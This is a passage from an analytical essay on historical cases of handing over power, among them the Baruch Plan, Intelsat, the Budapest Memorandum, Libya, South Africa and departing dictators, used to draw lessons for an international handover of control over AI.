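### What American officials were afraid of

Baruch's emphasis is typical of the American documents. Officials worried much more that the Authority would fail to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb than that it would mistreat the United States. In early 1946, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* warned that no realistic inspection system was yet in sight, that even 99 percent effectiveness would guarantee nothing, and that no great power was likely to trust reports by foreign inspectors. The chiefs wanted satisfactory safeguards before the United States disclosed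 any specialised technology. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure the rest of the world could not arm against the United States.

That is a fear that the receiver will be too weak, whereas the fear motive in the bargaining models is a fear that it will be too strong. Fixing one problem makes the other worse. To catch cheats, the Authority needed wide rights of access, the best scientists and a power to punish that no country could veto, and each of these would have made it more dangerous to a country it turned against. The Americans mostly chose to make the Authority strong, which suggests that they did not expect it to turn against them.

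Some American officials did want protection from the Authority, though. On 22 August 1946, Baruch's delegation met the American officers who sat on the United Nations Military Staff Committee. *Notes of a Meeting* (Department of State, 1946) records a discussion about who would decide that a stage was complete and the bombs could be given up. John Hancock, one of Baruch's associates, pointed out that the United States could not reserve this decision for itself, and that the treaty would probably leave it to the Authority. General Kenney proposed giving it to the Military Staff Committee instead. The committee reported to the Security Council, so this would keep the American veto. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another member of the delegation, thought the idea very good, although Baruch had said publicly two months earlier that violators must have no veto.

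General Groves, who had run the American bomb project, saw a practical weakness in Kenney's proposal. Only the Authority would understand the technical questions well enough to judge whether a stage was complete, so the committee would have to start from the Authority's own testimony. A veto is less useful to a member that cannot check the facts itself. Groves expected the stages to take at least five years even if they overlapped.

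Eberstadt also did not want the Authority to have unlimited power over where to put its plants, and suggested that it might need the Military Staff Committee's approval. This would again have given the United States a veto, in this case over decisions that the strategic balance depended on.

The meeting could not agree on what should happen to the bombs. Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council. Eberstadt doubted that other countries would accept this. He suggested that the United States hold the bombs in trust for a period, that a United Nations force then take them over, and that they finally be destroyed. General Cabell raised the idea of dividing bomb components among several powers so that none could use them alone. Others objected that a great power could veto putting the bombs together, and that a bomb in pieces could not deter anyone who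 moved quickly.

All this is evidence that officials feared how the Authority might use its discretion, such as by certifying a stage too early or putting too many plants in the wrong places. But nobody in the notes described it punishing the United States for Hiroshima or cutting the country off from atomic power. The notes only summarize one afternoon, and officials may have had fears they did not voice. Still, the wish to retain power is much better documented than any specific expectation of mistreatment.

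### The wish to keep the monopoly

A few documents show a motive that no guarantee from the Authority could have removed. When Baruch asked senior officers for advice in May 1946, Admiral Leahy, the President's military chief of staff, replied that the United States should accept no limit on bomb production until a system of inspection had been tested and the peace treaties with the defeated enemies had been ratified. He thought the bomb should be an advantage in negotiating those treaties. A perfectly trustworthy Authority would have satisfied only the first condition. The second is greed in the sense used here, though Leahy wanted the extra bargaining power for a limited time and for purposes he considered peaceful.

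Stimson had raised the trade-off the year before in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, where he asked how long the United States could safely enjoy its "momentary superiority" in the hope of getting what it wanted at the peace talks. He argued against holding on to that lead. He cared much less about whether the Soviet Union learned to make bombs in four years or twenty than about whether it would by then be a willing partner.

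Other statements fit either motive. At the August meeting Admiral Turner stressed that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, and he thought it potentially dangerous that the public believed otherwise. He might have wanted insurance against Soviet cheating, or simply to keep the bombs. Hancock declared that the delegation did not intend to compromise on its basic principles. Groves wanted to be sure that if the Soviet Union refused, the world would side with the United States.

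The same officials also had strong reasons to give up the monopoly, because they did not expect it to last. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought another great power could make atomic explosives within five to seven years with foreign help on specialised equipment, and within fifteen to twenty years without it. They also thought atomic weapons would be most effective against countries with concentrated industry, such as the United States. For them, the realistic alternative to international control was an arms race in which American cities would be unusually exposed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, sooner than even the shorter estimate.

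Together, the documents suggest that fear of Soviet cheating did most to shape the American terms. The usefulness of the monopoly mattered considerably less, and fear of the Authority itself less still. This ranking is tentative, partly because it is unclear how seriously anyone took the plan by the summer. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control. If so, officials in August may have been thinking less about what they could safely accept than about how a Soviet refusal would look.

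Some members of the administration could see how its behaviour looked to other countries. In a letter of July 1946, excerpted on History Matters, Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, listed the continued production of bombs, the atomic tests at Bikini and the search for air bases across half the globe. He feared these would convince other countries that the United States was only paying lip service to peace.

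### The Soviet answer

The Soviet Union, the country that was behind, made the clearest complaint that a receiver might abuse its power. Andrei Vyshinsky, a senior Soviet diplomat, argued that the American plan would create an international trust under American domination, because the United States could always count on a majority of the votes. According to the summary of his speech held by the National Library of New Zealand, he also objected that the Authority would act against violators by majority vote outside the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

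This is the worry of the former leader in the opening example, but the Soviet Union's position was weaker. At the end of 1946, ten members of the commission voted for its report, which included Baruch's proposals, and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. If the Authority had divided the same way, the other members could have penalised the Soviet Union whenever they agreed to. A country that is ahead in AI but has few allies resembles the United States of 1946 in its lead, but its place in the voting might be closer to the Soviet Union's.

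The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. Under it, countries would sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all their stocks within three months. *American Foreign Relations* notes that he made no provision for inspections. Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the proposal reversed the American order by putting disarmament before control.

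Under either order, one country would have had to trust the other during a dangerous interval. Baruch's stages would have required the Soviet Union to submit to surveys and controls for perhaps five years, by Groves's estimate, while the United States kept its bombs. The Soviet Union would also have had to trust the Americans to give up the bombs at the end, which Turner's remark suggests was far from certain. Gromyko's treaty would have required the United States to destroy its only bombs within three months and hope that nobody was secretly building new ones. Neither government could bind itself for that interval, so each proposed the order that put the risk on the other.

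The Soviet position on inspection softened during the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, describes a letter of 12 October in which Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned that the country looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November, Foreign Minister Molotov suggested that the Soviet Union call for permanent control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

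Probably no protection from the majority would have been enough. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and some forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation* reports that Oppenheimer told Baruch's team as early as April 1946 that he considered the plan entirely incompatible with the Soviet system. He favoured making an honourable proposal anyway, to find out whether the Soviet Union was willing to cooperate. The Soviet fear of the majority was reasonable, but Soviet diplomats could also use it to justify a refusal that Stalin would probably have wanted in any case.

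The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, so the ten votes in the commission achieved nothing. According to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, the plan had no real chance of adoption by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, citing mistrust that had been growing since early 1945, conflicting interests around the world and very different expectations of what an agreement would contain. On that reading, a better solution to the commitment problem would not alone have saved the Baruch Plan.

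### Intelsat's rules and the end of the American majority

In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives several reasons why it chose to share one instead. The government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and a jointly owned system would make better propaganda than an American one. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly network that served mainly rich countries. Other governments put no substantial pressure on the United States to share, though the system would need ground stations on their territory.

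In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of fifteen, to set up the system with foreign partners. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and bargained for the best terms they could get.

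Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. Newcomers could together receive at most 17 percent, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, and the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. (A 17 percent cut from 60.1 would leave 49.9, so the starting share was probably nearer 61.) The United States could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5 percent, which it could not get without some European support.

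For some of those decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so if those three sided with the Americans, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it. The United States had insisted on including the three countries as a counterweight to Europe. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

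The definitive agreements replaced these rules in February 1973, after negotiations that had begun in 1969.

| | Interim agreements, signed in 1964 | Definitive agreements, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1 percent at first, never below 50.5 percent | At most 40 percent, however much the country used the system |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |
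| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Possible through an agreed procedure |

The partners broke no promise when the United States lost its voting majority. To get that majority quickly, the United States had accepted interim agreements that obliged it to convene talks on permanent ones, in which every member could take part. All parties expected the American technological lead to shrink and the Europeans to have a stronger bargaining position by the time of those talks. According to Forethought, American negotiators understood in 1964 that they had to make promises about the later agreements to get control over the early ones, and they tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

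However, the parties did not fix the American share at 40 percent in 1964. They agreed that the rules would change, and that the new ones would keep the principle of a single global system and protect the members' investments. The other members could have pushed the American share down to 20 percent and been just as faithful to the bargain. A leader that accepts an expiry date therefore has to estimate how strong it will be on that date.

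The promise that mattered most in 1964 was the United States' promise to reopen the terms. The United States held the majority, the management and the only launchers in the West, so its partners had to trust it to keep that promise. It called the conference in 1969, as the agreements required. Intelsat is therefore better evidence that a leader can keep a promise to weaker partners than that a receiver can keep one to a former leader.

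### Why the loss was tolerable

By the time the United States lost its majority, it had obtained most of what it wanted. The early decisions mattered most, and the American government got its way on the most important one, the choice of geostationary satellites. These stay above one point on the equator and can serve cheap ground stations in poor countries. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered all continents in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. In Powell's model, a leader can accept a handover if it collects enough before its power declines, and the United States seems to have done that.

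The partners could also do little harm with their new votes. They could award contracts to European firms, raise the charges or replace COMSAT as manager, which they did, but they could not use Intelsat to disarm the United States or prevent it from launching satellites. The American armed forces had their own classified systems, and export controls made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from them. If the other members had treated the United States badly, it could have built another network at some expense, and the definitive agreements made separate systems easier to justify.

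COMSAT may have seen this differently. It was a private company with shareholders, and governments negotiated away its job of running the system. A national government can consider such a loss worth accepting for good relations with its allies, because it bears only part of the loss. An AI company whose government negotiated the transfer of its models to an international project would have reason to study COMSAT's experience more closely than that of the United States.

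A 40 percent share was also large. The United States no longer had a majority, but the other members could outvote it only if they were nearly united. Its traffic paid for a good part of the system, which gave the others a continuing reason to treat it well.

The sums were small compared with those expected from AI. Forethought puts the satellite communications market today at about 23 billion dollars a year and the AI market at over 600 billion. Its researchers argue that larger benefits could make an agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a lot. This is probably true for countries with little to lose. For the leader, larger benefits also raise the value of staying ahead and the amount that a hostile majority could take, so they could make an agreement easier or harder.

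### What two cases from one country can establish

In both cases the leader expected its lead to fade. The consultants of 1946 thought the atomic position would change profoundly within five to twenty years, and the negotiators of 1964 thought Europe would catch up in satellites. Sharing a lead is less of a sacrifice if it will disappear anyway. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to exchange later influence for early control if its dominance in AI grows over time. A developer whose systems speed up work on their successors might well expect its lead to grow, and neither case shows how such a leader would respond.

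The cases show that a leading state can seriously consider giving up control, and can accept a smaller role when the terms and timing suit it. They also suggest what a leader asks for. Officials in 1946 wanted plants on American soil, slow stages and a veto over the last step. Their successors in 1964 wanted a guaranteed majority during the years that mattered. Both groups preferred arrangements that did not rely on the receiver's promises, and did not look for ways to make those promises more believable.

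But neither case involved a powerful receiver facing a weakened former leader. The Atomic Development Authority was never created, so nobody can say whether it would have treated the United States fairly, and Intelsat could not threaten the country's safety. The two cases therefore don't test the bargaining models' central prediction, that a receiver with overwhelming power would break its promise. A test would need cases in which states or rulers gave up the means to defend themselves.

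It is also hard to say why Intelsat succeeded and the Baruch Plan failed, because any of several differences might explain it. Intelsat dealt with allies, involved low stakes and brought benefits early, whereas the Baruch Plan required agreement with a rival, concerned the most destructive weapon in existence and would have taken years to protect anyone. Intelsat might have failed too if the Soviet Union had been a founding member with a veto. The United States kept the first Intelsat negotiations away from the United Nations partly because it feared Soviet delay.

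The United States made both offers, so some of what they have in common may be particular to that country. It was a democracy with dependent allies, and both times its government was competing with the Soviet Union for the world's approval. An autocracy might fear different things from an international majority, and a company would have no army to fall back on. The two cases also exclude every lead that a government never offered to share. Those leads would be the best places to look for greed and control as motives, but they leave few records of negotiation to study.

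Zaidi and Dafoe treat the atomic episode as essentially a single observation, whose outcome one large shock could have changed, and recommend learning more from the decisions along the way than from the result. They also note that governments owned the early atomic industry, whereas companies lead in AI, and that inspectors can probably observe a nuclear test or trace uranium more easily than they can monitor AI development. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that such comparisons can be useful without close similarity, for instance by showing why an arrangement that worked for one technology would fail for another. For example, the designers of the 1946 geographical balance counted on a year between the seizure of a plant and the first useful stock of bombs, and an AI body would need another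 source of that delay.

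## What happened to states that gave up nuclear weapons

Ukraine, Libya and South Africa each gave up nuclear weapons or a programme to build them. All three made themselves weaker, which the United States never did under the Baruch Plan or Intelsat, so their cases are better evidence of how others treat a state that has disarmed. Russia later invaded Ukraine, NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and nobody attacked South Africa.

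### What Ukraine gave up and what Russia paid

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic and 2,500 tactical nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory. The strategic warheads alone outnumbered the arsenals of Britain, France and China combined, according to *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), an account by an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations. The tactical warheads went to Russia by May 1992, with little coordination. Ukrainian President Leonid Kravchuk told reporters in Washington that about half of them had left, and the next day said that nearly all had.

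The strategic warheads took longer. Kravchuk, Boris Yeltsin and Bill Clinton settled the terms in Moscow in the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994). Ukraine would send every warhead to Russia for dismantling, and Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations in exchange for the uranium inside. The United States would contribute at least 175 million dollars towards dismantling. Warheads and fuel were to move at the same time. In the first ten months, Ukraine would deliver at least 200 warheads and Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Ukrainian observers would watch the dismantling. Russia's atomic ministry was short of money, so the United States advanced it 60 million dollars to start the exchange.

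Both sides largely kept this part of the bargain, and the last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996. If Russia had stopped sending fuel, Ukraine could have stopped sending warheads, and neither would have lost more than a few months' deliveries. Ukraine lost this protection once it had no more warheads to withhold.

### Assurances and guarantees

Ukraine also wanted protection that would outlast the exchange. *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum* (Soldatenko, 2025) describes a Ukrainian draft treaty that would have obliged its signatories to consult on helping Ukraine if it were threatened and on sanctions against the state responsible. But James Baker, the US secretary of state until 1992, would only repeat commitments that the United States had already made elsewhere, and neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a treaty that needed the Senate's approval.

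On 5 December 1994, the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States and the British prime minister signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty*, usually called the Budapest Memorandum. The treaty in its title is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows only five states to have nuclear weapons. Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed their commitment "to respect the independence and sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine" and their obligation to "refrain from the threat or use of force" against it. They also promised not to use economic coercion or, with one exception, nuclear weapons against Ukraine.

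Only two of the memorandum's six clauses cover what happens after an attack or a broken promise. Under the fourth, the three powers would seek immediate action by the United Nations Security Council, but only against aggression involving nuclear weapons. Under the sixth, the signatories "will consult" if a question arises about the commitments.

The American negotiators used "assurance" to mean a state's political promise about its own conduct. They avoided "guarantee" because it suggested a deeper and perhaps legally binding commitment, like the American promise to defend NATO allies. Russia's assurance was only a promise from the state that Ukraine feared. An American guarantee would have added an outside enforcer, which Acemoglu found missing from bargains over political power.

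The Ukrainian and Russian texts of the Budapest Memorandum use the word for "guarantee". Pifer explains that "guarantee" and "assurance" both translate that way. When the three delegations compared the texts of the Trilateral Statement, the Americans therefore stated for the record that the word meant "assurance", the weaker term, and the others agreed. Soldatenko objects that both languages have a separate word for "assurance". He argues that the nuclear powers kept the memorandum's legal status vague on purpose, because Ukraine's parliament had demanded guarantees in a legal document before it would join the NPT. Yeltsin also spoke of guarantees. According to The White House's *Trilateral Meeting with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia on Security Issues* (1994), he said at the January meeting that Russia and the United States would give "full guarantees of security".

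### How the promise failed

Nobody could force Russia to comply, and it had a veto in the Security Council. The consultation clause helped settle a dispute over Tuzla Island in 2003. But in 2014, after annexing Crimea, Russia ignored attempts to consult. It also instigated fighting in the Donbas, and in February 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine.

Making the Budapest Memorandum legally binding would probably not have stopped Russia from invading Ukraine. *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) points out that Russia also violated the UN Charter and its 1997 friendship treaty with Ukraine. A firmer text might have changed what the United States owed. American negotiators had said that the United States would act if Russia broke its word, but would not send troops. By the end of 2024 it had given Ukraine well over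 100 billion dollars in military and financial aid, according to *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, published by CISAC, a research centre at Stanford. The American promise was therefore worth something, though much less than Ukraine had asked for.

Russia first attacked Ukraine almost 18 years after the last warhead left, when Yeltsin was no longer president. He may have meant to keep the promise he signed. Patell and Guest's two obstacles to a credible promise both apply, since Ukraine became weaker relative to Russia and different people came to govern Russia.

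Belarus and Kazakhstan also returned Soviet warheads to Russia and received similar memorandums on the same day, and Russia has not invaded either of them. Both had better relations with Moscow than Ukraine did, which is also why they gave up the weapons more readily, according to Pifer and colleagues. Russia made much the same promise to all three neighbours and broke it with Ukraine, the one it had quarrelled with from the start. This suggests that the promise itself had little influence on Russia's behaviour.

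### Could Ukraine have kept the weapons?

Ukraine had physical custody of the warheads but could not launch them. Only the Russian president had the briefcase and the code that unlocked the launch system, and the Russians had removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked his specialists for a button that would block a launch, but they could not build one. He had to rely on the loyalty of the general commanding the missiles in Ukraine and on a spoken code the two men shared.

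Keeping the arsenal would have been expensive for Ukraine. Soon after independence, missile officers and ministry officials in Kyiv spent a day reviewing what it would require. The warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years at most, and many would expire before 2000. Ukraine could not enrich uranium and had no test site. Pifer puts the cost of an independent force at billions of dollars at least, at a time when Ukraine's economy was collapsing. The government kept the review quiet, perhaps to protect its bargaining position.

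Other writers think Ukraine could have gained operational control of the weapons. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who believed Ukraine could have broken the Russian codes and gained full control within 12 to 18 months. The political scientist Andreas Umland, quoted by E-International Relations, thinks it could have made the arsenal "at least partially operational". Ukraine had uranium deposits, skilled engineers and factories that had built many of the Soviet Union's missiles. Some of the tactical weapons may also have lacked the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, though the tactical weapons were the first to leave Ukraine.

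Ukraine probably could have made a few weapons usable, but this would have taken a year or more, during which Russia would have had strong reason to attack and Ukraine would have had no Western support. CISAC suggests that war might have broken out in the 1990s, and that a Russian first strike could have destroyed most of the weapons in Ukraine. Yurii Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear group in parliament, nevertheless argued that Ukraine was safer with missiles it could not fire than with none. The missiles certainly gave Ukraine bargaining power.

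Historians also disagree about how frightened Ukrainian leaders were. Mariana Budjeryn, whose book prompted the exchange in Pifer and colleagues, found no widespread worry in the early 1990s about a major Russian war. But the Russian parliament claimed the Ukrainian port of Sevastopol in 1993, and Soldatenko reports that this alarmed Kyiv and hardened its position. An American arms-control lawyer recalls in Just Security's *Ukraine’s Ironclad Security Is Inseparable from Peace* that Kazakhstan soon dropped its demand for security guarantees but Ukraine never did. Both accounts could be right, since leaders may seek guarantees against a war they consider unlikely.

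Even if Ukraine was afraid, it had strong reasons to sign. The United States and Russia were pressing it hard, and refusing would have isolated it during an economic crisis. In the earlier numerical example, a leader that could get 60 by refusing signed only if it put the chance of betrayal below one in six. If refusing had been worth only 20, it would have signed at any chance below five in six. Ukraine's consent is therefore weak evidence that it trusted Russia.

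### Libya's programme and Gaddafi's fall

Libya had far less to give up, since it had centrifuges and a bomb design from a Pakistani smuggling network but no bomb. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Gaddafi announced that he would end the nuclear weapons programme. The United States flew the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee, and international inspectors checked what remained.

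In return for giving up its nuclear programme, Libya was to get aid and better relations with the West, according to a press report reprinted by National Review (2011). No public commitment obliged the United States or Britain to defend Gaddafi's government or to stay out of a Libyan civil war. If they failed to deliver, Libya could do little except restart a programme that was years from producing a weapon.

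Relations improved for several years. In early 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and he used the army against them. The Security Council authorised air strikes to protect civilians, and US and allied aircraft helped the rebels win. Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October.

Gaddafi had given up a possible means of deterring intervention, and in 2011 the countries that had persuaded him to do so intervened. Western governments can say that they broke no promise, because they had made none about a civil war, and that they were responding to what he did that year, but the distinction would have mattered little to him.

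It is doubtful that Libya gave up a real deterrent. *North Korea calls Pence 'stupid,' threatens 'nuclear showdown' amid summit jitters* (Allen, 2018) describes the programme as early-stage. Libya would have needed to finish a bomb within about eight years, under sanctions and without provoking an attack. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, so a Libyan plant might not have survived either. A bomb would also have been of little use against rebels in Libya's own cities.

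A few working bombs might well have kept NATO out of Libya in 2011. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, a *New York Times* analysis early in the unrest discussed how much easier Libya was to deal with without nuclear weapons. In 2003, though, Gaddafi had to choose between a poor chance of getting a deterrent, with years of sanctions along the way, and a better life without one. Giving up the programme may have been reasonable then, even though it ended badly for him.

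The uprising threatened Gaddafi and his circle, and many Libyans welcomed the intervention. A head of government or chief executive considering an AI handover might similarly worry that terms acceptable to their country or company could leave them personally imprisoned or ruined.

### The lesson North Korea drew

Within days of the first air strikes on Libya in March 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's 2003 disarmament deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", as PRI (2011) and others reported. After a later nuclear test, North Korean state media spoke of the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned their nuclear programmes halfway, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*.

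Comparisons between North Korea and Libya disrupted diplomacy in 2018. John Bolton, the American national security advisor, recommended the Libyan model for North Korea, and Vice President Mike Pence later repeated the comparison. Choe Son Hui, a North Korean vice foreign minister, called Pence a "political dummy". President Trump cancelled his planned summit with Kim Jong Un the same day, citing the "open hostility" of the North Korean statement (Korea Policy Institute, *North Korea Rejects the Libya Model; U.S Cancels the June 12 Summit*, 2018). The two leaders still met in Singapore later that year.

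Kim repeated the argument in September 2025, when he told North Korea's parliament that the world "already knows well" what the United States does after making other countries disarm (OPB, *North Korea’s Kim Jong Un ready to talk if U.S. drops denuclearization*, 2025). In March 2026 he pledged to make the country's nuclear status irreversible (The Public’s Radio, 2026).

These statements are poor evidence of why North Korea has nuclear weapons. It rejected the Libyan model and carried out a nuclear test in 2006, when Gaddafi was still in power and his bargain seemed to be working. His fall cannot have caused that decision, but it gave the government a respectable reason for something it wanted to do anyway. It may still have made North Korea's position harder to change. Yang Moo-jin of the University of North Korean Studies in Seoul told DW in 2026 that recent events had reinforced Pyongyang's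 old argument that the regime needs nuclear weapons to survive.

For anyone proposing an AI handover, the effect on onlookers may matter as much as Kim's sincerity. In the formal models, a receiver might treat its first partner well to attract later ones. The governments that intervened in Libya in 2011 had a similar reason to leave Gaddafi alone, since they were still trying to disarm North Korea, but they intervened anyway when they faced a more urgent problem.

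### South Africa dismantled its own bombs

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs. After F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, it dismantled them without handing any to another state. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and accepted international inspections, and in 1993 de Klerk publicly disclosed that the bombs had existed.

South Africa dismantled its bombs before acknowledging that it had them, so it could not bargain over them openly and received no promise of protection comparable to the Budapest Memorandum. It could expect to escape the isolation brought on by its nuclear program as well as by apartheid. It had no outside enforcer and little need for one, and no state has attacked it since it disarmed.

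The usual explanation for South Africa's safety is that it had no strong enemy. Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, Namibia became independent in 1990, and Soviet influence in the region was collapsing. No neighbour's army could threaten South Africa's. On this view, the country gave up its bombs because it was already safe, so its later safety is not evidence that disarming is safe.

Supporters of disarmament could reply that giving up the bombs also helped keep enemies away. A South Africa that had kept them might have faced sanctions for longer, and its neighbours might have looked for nuclear-armed protectors. Carl Robichaud argues in Asterisk that most countries have weighed the costs and benefits and decided they are better off without the bomb. South Africa's experience fits this, but there is no way to separate the effect of disarming from the effect of peace in the region.

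South Africa also kept the scientists who had built its bombs and, under inspection, the highly enriched uranium from inside them. If the region had turned dangerous, it could have left the NPT and tried to rebuild. Some observers suspect that the white minority government gave up the bomb to keep it from its successors, who would soon be the African National Congress. If so, the government was more worried about who would control the weapons next than about any foreign attack.

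### How an AI handover differs

None of the three states gave up a growing source of wealth. Nuclear weapons cost money every year, and the most valuable thing in Ukraine's warheads was uranium usable as reactor fuel, so greed, in the sense used here, could play only a small part in these decisions. A leader in AI would be giving up a technology that earns money and may earn more each year, so it might refuse to hand over control even if it fully believed the promise of protection.

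Ukraine's warheads were also ageing and it could not replace them, so its bargaining position was likely to weaken the longer it waited. That gave it a reason to make a deal early, which an actor leading in AI would not have if it expected its lead to grow.

The receivers gained little usable power from these handovers. Russia already had most of the roughly 30,000 Soviet warheads and had agreed to dismantle the ones that Ukraine sent. But it could use some of the other equipment, including bombers and long-range missiles that it received in exchange for writing off Ukrainian debt. In 2022, according to Washington International Diplomatic Academy's *Could a Breached 1994 Accord Provide Diplomatic Cover for Ukraine Talks?*, the Ukrainian military found missiles from an old Ukrainian cache in the rubble of Russian attacks. A receiver of AI models and data centres would presumably use all of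 them, so the handover would strengthen the receiver at the same time as it weakened the leader.

Ukraine also kept a conventional army after giving up its nuclear weapons, and that army saved the country by stopping the Russian advance on Kyiv in 2022. If AI comes to decide conventional wars and cyberattacks as well, an actor that hands over control of its advanced AI might have no other way to defend itself.

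None of the three states was a world leader. The United States and Russia could threaten Ukraine with isolation, and in a May 1992 phone call Baker spoke so harshly to its foreign minister that an American official said he had never heard one man speak to another that way. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on the United States over AI. A leading state could hold out for better terms or refuse any deal. A company facing its own government would be closer to Ukraine's position, because it would have physical custody of something valuable that a much stronger party was demanding.

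Verification would also be harder for AI than for warheads. Ukrainian observers could watch Russian technicians dismantle a warhead and know it was gone. A receiver that promised to delete a dangerous model could keep a copy on a few hard drives, and the former leader's inspectors would have no reliable way to find it.

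## What happened to rulers and rebels who gave up power

Three cases as different as Ukraine, Libya and South Africa cannot show how often giving up power ends badly. There are many more cases of dictators leaving office and rebels disarming, so political scientists can count what happened to them afterwards. On average, they fared better when they had formal protections or an outside guarantor, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference the protections caused.

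### Dictators who left a constitution behind

*Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) examined 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. Like Acemoglu's ruler, who could not make the citizens pay his pension, a departing dictator cannot enforce the bargain under which he gives up power. Politicians who took no part in that bargain have even less reason to honour it than those who made it. A dictatorship can try to protect itself by writing a constitution that stays in force under the new democracy.

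Albertus and Menaldo looked at the last ruler before each transition to democracy. They counted him as punished if he was exiled, was imprisoned or died violently within a year of leaving office.

| Constitution of the new democracy | Transitions | Last ruler punished | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the dictatorship | 54 | 5 | 9 percent |
| New, or restored from an earlier democracy | 59 | 14 | 24 percent |

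None of the five rulers punished under an inherited constitution died. In the regressions, an inherited constitution lowered the probability of punishment by 15 percentage points, or by 19 after adjusting for the ruler's record in international conflicts.

Such constitutions usually work by leaving the old elite able to block decisions. South Africa's constitution of 1993 kept the outgoing ruling party in a shared government until 1999 and protected soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement. Even a large minority can sometimes protect a former ruler. In Bulgaria the former communists got the government to drop corruption charges against Andrey Lukanov, who had led the country before its transition. They held only 44 percent of the seats in parliament, not much more than the 40 percent of votes in the opening example.

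The 113 cases provide less evidence than they appear to, because only 19 of the rulers were punished. If one of the 14 had escaped punishment, a simple comparison of the two rates would no longer be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Some of the coding is also debatable. The list of outgoing dictators includes the British prime minister William Gladstone, and it counts the Irish leader Michael Collins as punished because he died in an ambush during the civil war of 1922.

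The one-year limit is meant to exclude punishment for things a ruler did after leaving, but a promise of safety has to last much longer than a year. Augusto Pinochet of Chile counts as unpunished, although his immunity as a senator for life eventually failed, as Tanaka (2016) notes in *Retirement Planning for Dictators*. Ukraine would also count as a success by this standard. Albertus and Menaldo partly address this problem by also measuring how long former dictators lived after leaving office. Those who left a constitution behind lived longer.

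A bigger problem is that the two groups left office in different ways. A dictatorship that can impose a constitution on its successors is usually still strong enough to negotiate its exit. The other group includes Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, who did not give up power voluntarily and whose opponents executed him after his regime collapsed. Albertus and Menaldo recognised that the strongest dictators might get the constitution they wanted and escape punishment for reasons other than that constitution.

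To deal with this, they used instrumental variables, which here are factors that make an inherited constitution more likely but don't otherwise affect whether the ruler is safe. If countries with more of such a factor punish fewer rulers, the constitution is presumably the reason. The two instruments were how long a country had had an organised state and whether the dictatorship's legislature had real power over the executive. Going from the shortest history of statehood to the longest raised the probability of an inherited constitution by 65 percentage points, and an effective legislature raised it by 21. Where these instruments made an inherited constitution more likely, rulers were also punished less.

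This test is not very convincing, because countries with old states and working legislatures may treat former rulers better whatever constitution they have. Albertus and Menaldo reply that some powerful dictators without such a constitution were punished, such as Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, while some weak ones with one were not, such as B. J. Habibie of Indonesia. These cases show that personal strength is not the whole explanation, but they don't rule out other influences. Albertus and Menaldo also found that their two instruments gave compatible answers, but two instruments with the same bias would also agree.

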